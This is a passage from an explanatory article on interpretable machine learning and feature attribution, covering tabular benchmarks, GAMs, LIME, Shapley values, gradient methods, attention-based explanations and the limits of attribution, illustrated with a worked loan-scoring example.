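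But LightGBM, a popular program for building such ensembles, is no longer close to the best. Neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, can now make predictions for a new dataset without separate training. TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. In one leaderboard in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a tuned LightGBM was third, 37 points behind the leader. By October 2026 it was 25th of 99, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of the new networks. It was 371 points behind TabFM, a Google network in sixth place. *TabPFN-3* (2026) equates a 400-point gap with a 91% chance of winning on a given dataset, so TabFM's chance against LightGBM is about 89%.

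Elo measures how often a method wins, so the margins may still be small. On average, the best method for each dataset had 17% less error than LightGBM. A reduction of that size would raise an AUC of 0.91 to about 0.925. Even so, the 2026 leaderboard makes Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems look too strong, although TabArena doesn't separate noisy datasets from the others. The leaderboard also weakens the evidence that interpretable models are no less accurate, because an EBM that only matches LightGBM would also trail the new networks.

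These networks could also help build better interpretable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using the networks to choose which pairwise terms a GAM should include.

### Images, labour and size

Interpretable models are much harder to build for images and language. A GAM for photographs would need a curve for every pixel, and a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate these fields and attributes this partly to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

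For images, she recommends making part of the network readable. Her group's prototype network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person can see which two throats it matched but may not be able to tell why. Concept bottleneck models are also partly readable, because they predict named concepts before the final output.

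Interpretable models can also take more work to build. Someone has to turn raw records into meaningful features, and finding the best small model is computationally harder than fitting a large one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. In her work predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She admits that many organisations have nobody trained to build interpretable models.

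A model can also be readable in form but too large to understand. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even six levels allow 64 endings. In their tests, EBM was among the most accurate methods for predicting numbers and had a slight lead for yes-or-no outcomes, but an EBM can contain dozens of graphs (the pneumonia model had 56).

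Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise graphs from methods such as EBM are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He replaces each one with a single smooth bump. On six datasets, his models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pairwise terms. Adding more bumps can improve accuracy but gives practitioners more graphs to check.

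## Attribution by removing features: LIME and Shapley values

When a model is too large to read, you can find out what a feature contributes by hiding it and running the model again. If applicant A has a job, and A's score falls when the bank's model runs without that information, the job was raising the score.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so something has to replace it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 published methods all work by removing features and differ in three choices: what replaces a hidden feature, which model behaviour the method measures (usually the score, sometimes the error), and how it condenses many comparisons into a summary. These choices can be combined in any way, and the team built more than 60 new methods from new combinations.

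No replacement is completely neutral. Setting income to zero turns an applicant into someone unusually poor. Painting part of a photograph grey creates an image unlike most of the model's training images. Blurring seems less disruptive, but a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Many methods therefore take replacement values from other people or images in the data, which requires choosing which people or images to use.

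### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, is the simplest of these methods. It covers one patch of a photograph at a time and records how far the score drops. Hiding A's job by setting it to zero lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2, so the job gets an attribution of 0.2. A's other two features are already zero, so hiding them changes nothing.

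Occlusion miscounts interactions between features. For example, suppose an applicant with a job, a home and no default scores 0.8. Hiding the job lowers the score by 0.5 and hiding the home lowers it by 0.4, a total of 0.9, but the applicant scores only 0.6 more than the empty application. The total is too high because occlusion counts the 0.3 interaction twice. Occlusion therefore lacks *completeness*, the property that attributions sum to the score minus the baseline score. It undercounts either-or penalties like the one in the first section, giving both features zero.

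Avoiding both mistakes requires hiding features in groups, and each extra feature doubles the number of possible groups. LIME and Shapley values are two ways of summarising how the model's output changes when different groups are hidden.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a small surrogate model around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

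1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make altered copies by removing random selections of these pieces.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using no more than K pieces. The coefficients are the explanation.

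In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

f is the model, x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists which pieces the copy kept. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω rules out any surrogate with more than K pieces. Trying every set of K pieces would take too long, so LIME chooses the pieces with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate using only those pieces.

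Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere, and this could not be seen from its accuracy.

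On a 2016 laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain a prediction from Google's Inception image network. LIME cannot explain some patterns however long it runs. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the sepia colour covers the whole image.

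LIME's explanation of the loan model depends heavily on σ. Suppose LIME uses all eight possible applicants as copies of A, and that the squared distance is the number of features that differ. With a very small σ, the coefficients are 0.2 for a job, 0.4 for a home and −0.2 for a default, which are the effects of changing one feature of A at a time. With a very large σ, they are 0.35, 0.25 and −0.2, the same as in the additive model of the previous section. Home ownership therefore has a larger coefficient than the job when σ is small and a smaller one when σ is large, and LIME's objective doesn't determine which ranking is right. At σ = 1, the coefficients are about 0.28, 0.32 and −0.2, and the surrogate gives A a score of 0.42, while the true score is 0.4.

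Random sampling also makes LIME's explanations vary. Imagine that LIME drew only two altered copies of A, neither with a default. If one had neither a job nor a home and the other had only a home, the fitted coefficient for a home would be 0.1. If one had both and the other had only a home, it would be 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight. Drawing thousands of copies also helps, but with thirty features, even 5,000 copies cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. When two features are nearly interchangeable, Lasso may also select different ones on different runs. Running LIME several times with different random seeds is an easy way to check how much its explanations vary.

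Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, a Shapley method and removing features one at a time on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on how complex the dataset was and how its features were distributed. Models that predicted better did not always have better explanations.

### Shapley values

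In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when some of them work better together. To apply the rule to a model, treat the features as the members and the score as the earnings. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in the score when it appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

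$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n features, S is a set that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the most widely used version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They argue for it by showing that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the attributions and the baseline score add up to the model's score. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination,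 its attribution does not fall.

The last property, which they call consistency, is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with a small decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. An older method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the tree splits on fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. If the risk for everyone with a cough is then raised by 10, the retrained tree splits on cough first, and the credit for cough falls from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. The Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

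Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original tree to 34 people online and asked them to divide the credit between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that people find the Shapley values plausible, but it doesn't measure whether the values are faithful to the model.

The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only for a given definition of v(S). A different way of hiding features gives a different v, and therefore different Shapley values.

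### Applicant A and the choice of baseline

Suppose first that hidden features are set to zero. A's score is then 0.4 when the job is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, regardless of which other features are visible. So the Shapley values are 0.2 for the job and 0 for both home ownership and default.

Now suppose that hidden features take values from a population in which each feature is 1 for half of the people, independently of the others. The baseline score is this population's average, 0.325. The expected score depends on what has been revealed about A:

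| Facts revealed about A | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.325 |
| Has a job | 0.5 |
| Has no home | 0.2 |
| Has a job and no home | 0.3 |

Revealing the job adds 0.175 if it comes before home ownership and 0.1 if it comes after. The two cases are equally likely, so the job's value is the average, 0.1375. Revealing that A has no home subtracts 0.125 if it comes before the job and 0.2 if it comes after, so its value is −0.1625. Revealing that A has no default adds 0.1 in every order. The three values sum to 0.075, which is A's score of 0.4 minus the baseline of 0.325.

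The missing home contributes nothing with the zero baseline but makes the largest contribution with the population baseline. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different things. The first explains why A scored more than someone with no job, no home and no default, and the second explains why A scored more than the average applicant. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical equivalent. With a baseline of older men, the attributions explain why one older man's risk of death differs from that of other older men, and age and sex contribute little.

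The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on how a column is coded. If the bank recorded "rents" instead of "owns a home", with 1 and 0 swapped, zero would mean a homeowner. A's values would become 0.35 for the job and −0.25 for renting, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Chen and colleagues give a similar case in which being male contributes either 0 or −10 to the same prediction, depending on which sex is coded as 0. They prefer a population baseline to a fixed one partly for this reason.

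Applicants can't rely on attributions to decide what to change, whichever baseline is used. With the zero baseline, A's home ownership gets an attribution of 0, yet buying a home is the only single change that would get A the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limitation for SHAP and a related gradient method in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

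Shapley values also hide interactions, because they divide each joint effect among the features involved. Lundberg and colleagues' *SHAP interaction values* show the joint effects separately. For applicant A and the population baseline, the job contributes 0.175 on its own, the missing home −0.125 and the absence of a default 0.1. The job and the missing home together contribute a further −0.075, as in the previous section's pairwise table.

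### The cost of computing them

The formula requires v(S) for every subset of features, and with a population baseline each v(S) is an average over many model runs. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any model, treats the problem as a regression. They found that LIME's final step returns Shapley values if the weights no longer depend on distance but only on how many features a copy keeps:

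$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features get more weight than copies that keep about half. With 15 features, a copy that hides one feature gets about 1,700 times the weight of a copy that hides seven. Copies that keep all or none of the features get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the real score and the baseline exactly. This prevents the 0.42 error in the LIME example.

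In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets of features instead of trying all of them. If it tries 2,000 subsets and fills in the missing features with values from 100 other applicants, explaining one decision takes 200,000 runs of the model. The result is an estimate that varies a little each time the explanation is computed, as LIME's does.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed for decision trees and tree ensembles, is exact and much faster. Calculating the values directly takes time proportional to TL2ⁿ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of endings in any tree, and n is the number of features. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once, tracking the share of subsets of each size that would reach each ending, so it doesn't have to list the subsets. This cuts the time to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and trees ten questions deep, 2ⁿ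 is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The method relies on tree structure, so it doesn't help with a neural network or with a model that an auditor can only query.

### When features are correlated

In the population above, the bank could not infer anything about home ownership from a person's job. Real features are rarely so independent, and researchers disagree about how to hide one feature when it can be inferred from others.

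Suppose the application form also records whether the applicant pays property tax. In this population the answer always matches home ownership, and the model doesn't use it. *Interventional* removal (also called marginal removal) fills in hidden features from the whole population, whatever the visible ones are, so property tax gets a value of 0 and A's other values stay the same. *Conditional* removal fills in hidden features only from people who match A on the visible ones. Revealing that A pays no property tax then also reveals that A owns no home, so the expected score drops. Property tax and home ownership get −0.075 each, and the job gets 0.125.

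Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model never uses if it is correlated with features the model does use. In a real example that Chen and colleagues mention, a model that predicted deaths did not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. An auditor might want this behaviour, even though it looks like a mistake. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, conditional values can give ethnicity some of the credit, while interventional values give it none. But conditional values would also credit ethnicity if the model used income for legitimate reasons and income happened to differ between groups.

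The objection to interventional removal is that it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as homeowners who pay no property tax. This is harmless for the loan formula, which gives a sensible output for every input. But a learned model was not trained on such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that interventional values can therefore mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

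Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only option consistent with the standard rules of probability. Chen and colleagues accept both, using conditional values to study what information a model draws on and interventional values to study how it computes its output. Interventional values seem the better fit for a refusal notice in the United States, which must state factors the lender actually considered and so could not name property tax.

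In practice, researchers have often chosen between conditional and interventional removal based on how much computation each requires. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, and their software computes interventional values by default. The term "SHAP values" can therefore refer to either version, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

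Conditional values are hard to compute because they depend on data from people who match the applicant. Few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use Chen and colleagues' example, and fewer still also match on several other features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional values are very sensitive to such gaps in the data. Researchers usually train an extra model to estimate the missing averages, but errors in that model cause errors in the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead makes the estimates with pretrained networks for tables, like those that now lead the TabArena benchmark.

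### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause a separate problem when a bank retrains its model. Because property tax always matches home ownership, a formula that used property tax in place of H would give every real applicant the same score as the original. Training might produce either formula, depending on the random seed. Interventional values would assign A's −0.1625 to home ownership under one formula and to property tax under the other, correctly describing the model each time. Conditional values would be the same for both, because the formulas give different scores only when property tax and home ownership don't match, which never happens among real applicants.

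This follows from the Rashomon effect, so it must happen sometimes, but how often it happens in practice is less certain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, reports unstable importance rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure needs independent confirmation. The preprint also misstates earlier theory. It says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but their paper is about the limits of methods such as SHAP that have both.

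Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting two features as tied if their order keeps changing from model to model. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which features matter for predicting defaults, but less useful to applicant A, who was refused by one particular model.

### Making a biased model look harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Suppose a lender wants to refuse members of one ethnic group and hide this from an auditor. The explanation method queries the lender's system with altered copies of real applications, and a copy might describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The lender trains a classifier to detect such copies, then sends real applications to a discriminatory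 model and anything that looks artificial to a harmless one. Since most of the explanation method's queries are artificial, the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. Slack and colleagues built systems like this from lending and criminal justice data, and the explanations often failed to show the feature that was driving the decisions.

One proposed defence is to generate more realistic copies, either with conditional removal or with a model trained to produce believable applicants. This works only if the lender's classifier can't recognise the copies. Another is to try to detect the trick by checking whether the model behaves differently on real and artificial records. An auditor who can inspect the deployed code might find the second classifier. One who can only send queries could submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in ethnicity, as Arcuschin and colleagues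 did with a language model.

A bank can also change the explanation without changing the model. If it drew its baseline from a population in which only 10% of people owned homes, A's lack of a home would contribute −0.0325 instead of −0.1625. That would drop from the largest of the three contributions to the smallest, and every number in the report would still be correct. An auditor should therefore choose the baseline population, or at least see how the bank chose it.

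## Attribution by tracing gradients through a network

Methods that remove features have to run the model many times. If the model is a neural network and its internals are available, a single backward pass can compute the *gradient* for every input at once. An input's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a network already uses gradients, so the software for computing them exists. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used gradients to draw saliency maps, setting each pixel's brightness according to the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels.

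Taking gradients of the loan model requires treating its features as continuous, so that H can be 0.1 as well as 0 or 1. At applicant A, the gradient is 0.2 for the job, 0.4 for home ownership and −0.2 for default. Raising H from 0 to 0.1 would therefore add 0.04 to A's score. In this formula, the same rate holds up to H = 1, where the score reaches 0.8. In a neural network, the rate can change after a very small change in the input, and the gradient contains no information about how the score changes further away.

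### Noise and SmoothGrad

The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Image networks can behave similarly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe gradients that fluctuate sharply between images a person can't tell apart, which makes saliency maps speckled.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the gradients computed for them. For the function above, the average is close to 1. The amount of computation grows with the number of copies. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) cite a recommendation of 50 copies but used 200 for photographs and 1,500 for tabular data.

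The user also has to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the speckle, and too much mixes in gradients from inputs that the network treats differently. If the network's gradients really do vary sharply between nearby inputs, the smoothed map describes a smoother network than the one that made the decision, even though the map looks more convincing.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

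An important feature can also have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score equal to 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the entire score. This is called saturation, and SmoothGrad doesn't fix it unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloped part of the function.

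Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by how far each feature moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1.

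Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. For an applicant with a job, a home and no default, and an all-zero baseline, the gradient for the job rises from 0.2 to 0.5 along the path from the baseline to the applicant, and the gradient for the home rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Averaging each gradient along the path gives attributions of 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to the 0.6 difference in score. The gradients measured only at the applicant's own values would sum to 0.9, the same double counting that occlusion produces.

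Those attributions equal the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always match. For example, if the score is the smaller of two feature values, the features are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values average over many paths, so the proof doesn't rule them out, and the researchers acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

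Integrated Gradients usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. By comparison, a Shapley estimate for a 100-by-100 image would take 10,000 runs of the model to reveal the pixels in just one order. Users can check the Integrated Gradients approximation by adding up the attributions and comparing the total with the change in the model's score between the baseline and the input.

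The method has found faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required, it showed that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, it gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led the team to find a flaw in the network's design.

Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, an animal's black body can't get any. A variant called Expected Gradients averages over many baselines. If the baselines are the eight possible loan applicants, A's missing home gets −0.1625, the same as its Shapley value with the population baseline.

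Integrated Gradients can also accumulate noise on the part of the path where the score has stopped changing but individual gradients still fluctuate. Some variants stop early, and others choose a path that avoids steep gradients. Wang and colleagues conclude that visible noise remains despite these changes.

### Redistributing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the score as an amount to divide. Starting at the output, each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

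$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

R is a neuron's relevance, meaning its share of the score, a is its activity, and w is the weight of a connection. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, so they would receive 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. Adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the total, to the total limits these large values but loses some relevance.

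LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the user must choose a rule for each type of layer, and different rules give different maps. According to Wang and colleagues, the simplest rule is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying each input by its gradient. It therefore has the same saturation problem and assigns zero relevance to x = 2 in the earlier example.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by comparing every neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. It replaces the gradient with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and max(0, 1 − x) falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5 instead of zero, so x gets its full attribution of 1. DeepLIFT needs one more forward pass than LRP.

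Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios don't combine across layers the way gradients do, so the answer can depend on how someone built the network. They give two networks that always produce the same output:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. A method has *implementation invariance* if it gives equal attributions to networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have this property. A loan applicant would want it, but an engineer studying how one particular network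 does its calculation might not.

### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, turn a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the picture the network detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) estimates which maps mattered for one class, such as "dog", and shows where they were active.

Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Suppose there are two maps, one with a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 4 in some cell, and the other with a weight of −0.2 and an activity of 5 in the same cell.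 The cell's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its heat maps are smooth partly because they are coarse. In a common design, the last feature maps are 7 by 7, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel block of a 224-by-224 image. Averaging the gradients can hide a pattern that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, and setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class. If a photograph contains several dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight only one.

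### Attention in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and at each layer a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like a ready-made explanation. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies on models that combine several kinds of input and found that attention was the most common basis for explanations.

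In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. For many inputs they could also substitute very different weights with almost no change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one input at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, so perhaps no trained network would produce those weights. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

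Both teams mainly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. Transformers have many, which makes raw attention weights harder to defend as explanations. A weight shows how much of a token's information a layer used, but not what effect that information had. For example, a full stop with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Information also bypasses attention through skip connections, which carry each token's vector forward unchanged. Kibria and colleagues note that researchers have rarely examined these connections closely.

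Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) accounts for skip connections by mixing each layer's attention weights with a direct link from every token to itself, then multiplies the results across layers. It gives the same map for every output. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues made the map specific to the chosen output by also using gradients and relevance for that output, but their method discards negative contributions.

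AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, adapts LRP's rules to transformers. Attention multiplies attention weights by token values, and both depend on the input. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would count the product twice, as happens with the loan model's 0.3JH term, so AttnLRP assigns half of the product's relevance to each. It has separate rules for the other steps and takes about as much computation as one backward pass for each output token explained.

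Long documents make all of this harder. With 100,000 tokens, a single table of attention weights has 10 billion entries, and current software avoids storing such tables. Several recent methods therefore attribute an answer to sentences or passages instead of tokens. ContextCite (2024) deletes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the original answer changes and fits a sparse linear surrogate, much as LIME does. TracLLM (2025) splits the text into groups, keeps those that contribute most and splits them again. With 1,000 passages, repeated halving would take about ten rounds. AttnTrace (2025) uses attention weights but averages only the largest ones in each passage so that unimportant tokens don't dilute the result.

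Methods that delete one passage at a time can miss a fact that appears in two passages, because deleting either one leaves the fact in the other. For the same reason, occlusion misses a penalty that either of two features can trigger.

### Equal attributions, different behaviour

With the all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives A's missing home an attribution of exactly 0, as the Shapley calculation did. But the gradient for that feature is 0.4, and having a home would get A the loan.

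A different baseline would remove this zero, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a similar problem remains when the baseline differs from the applicant's value. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and is linear. A method is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and the usual interventional SHAP values, but not to conditional Shapley values, because they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

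The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough. Near the applicant, the class must allow the behaviours the user is trying to tell apart, and elsewhere it must allow those behaviours to continue in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. Suppose two models use only income, and both score an applicant 0.4 at her actual income of $30,000 and 0.2 at the baseline of zero income. Around $30,000, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls, but completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 in both. A third model could match the first exactly around $30,000 but score 0.6 at zero income, which would make its attribution −0.2. Linearity extends the argument to models with other features, because adding features that a model ignores doesn't change the attribution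 for income.

An applicant seeking recourse needs to know whether raising a feature would raise the score, but a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that it would. A feature with zero attribution can also still affect the output, which matters when developers look for spurious features, such as a hospital watermark that affects a diagnosis from an X-ray. If an analyst uses attributions to sort models by whether they respond to the watermark, the success rates the analyst can guarantee for the two groups sum to at most 1. A coin flip already achieves this, with 0.5 for each group.

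The gradient does better on questions about small enough changes to the input, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at that input. It can fail for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested these predictions on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 examples. They moved each tested feature's value by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction of change raised the output and whether the feature's effect was large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about whether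 a heat map can find a larger object.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that attributions alone can't rule out a misleading model, but it doesn't prove that a bank's model is misleading. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their behaviour near the applicant determines their behaviour everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curved models that the theorem doesn't cover. For a certain range of baselines, the attribution had the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of those models.

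They propose stating the question precisely and querying the model. For applicant A, one query with H = 1 answers the question. Continuous features need more queries, because the score might jump between the values tested. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect for one feature. For ten watermark pixels changed together, it takes about 20,000 queries to raise the chance above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best for narrow questions.

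### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several of these methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign, but rarely about differences in the numbers, since the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

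The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. On criminal justice records with seven features, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed, as their definitions would suggest. The first pair measures sensitivity near the input, while the second also accounts for the input's value, often relative to a baseline of zero. For A's missing home, the first pair gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.

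The methods generally disagreed more on a loan dataset with 20 features, and more still on news text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

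In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it and gradient-times-input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations and could reject the one that reveals a strange fault in the model.

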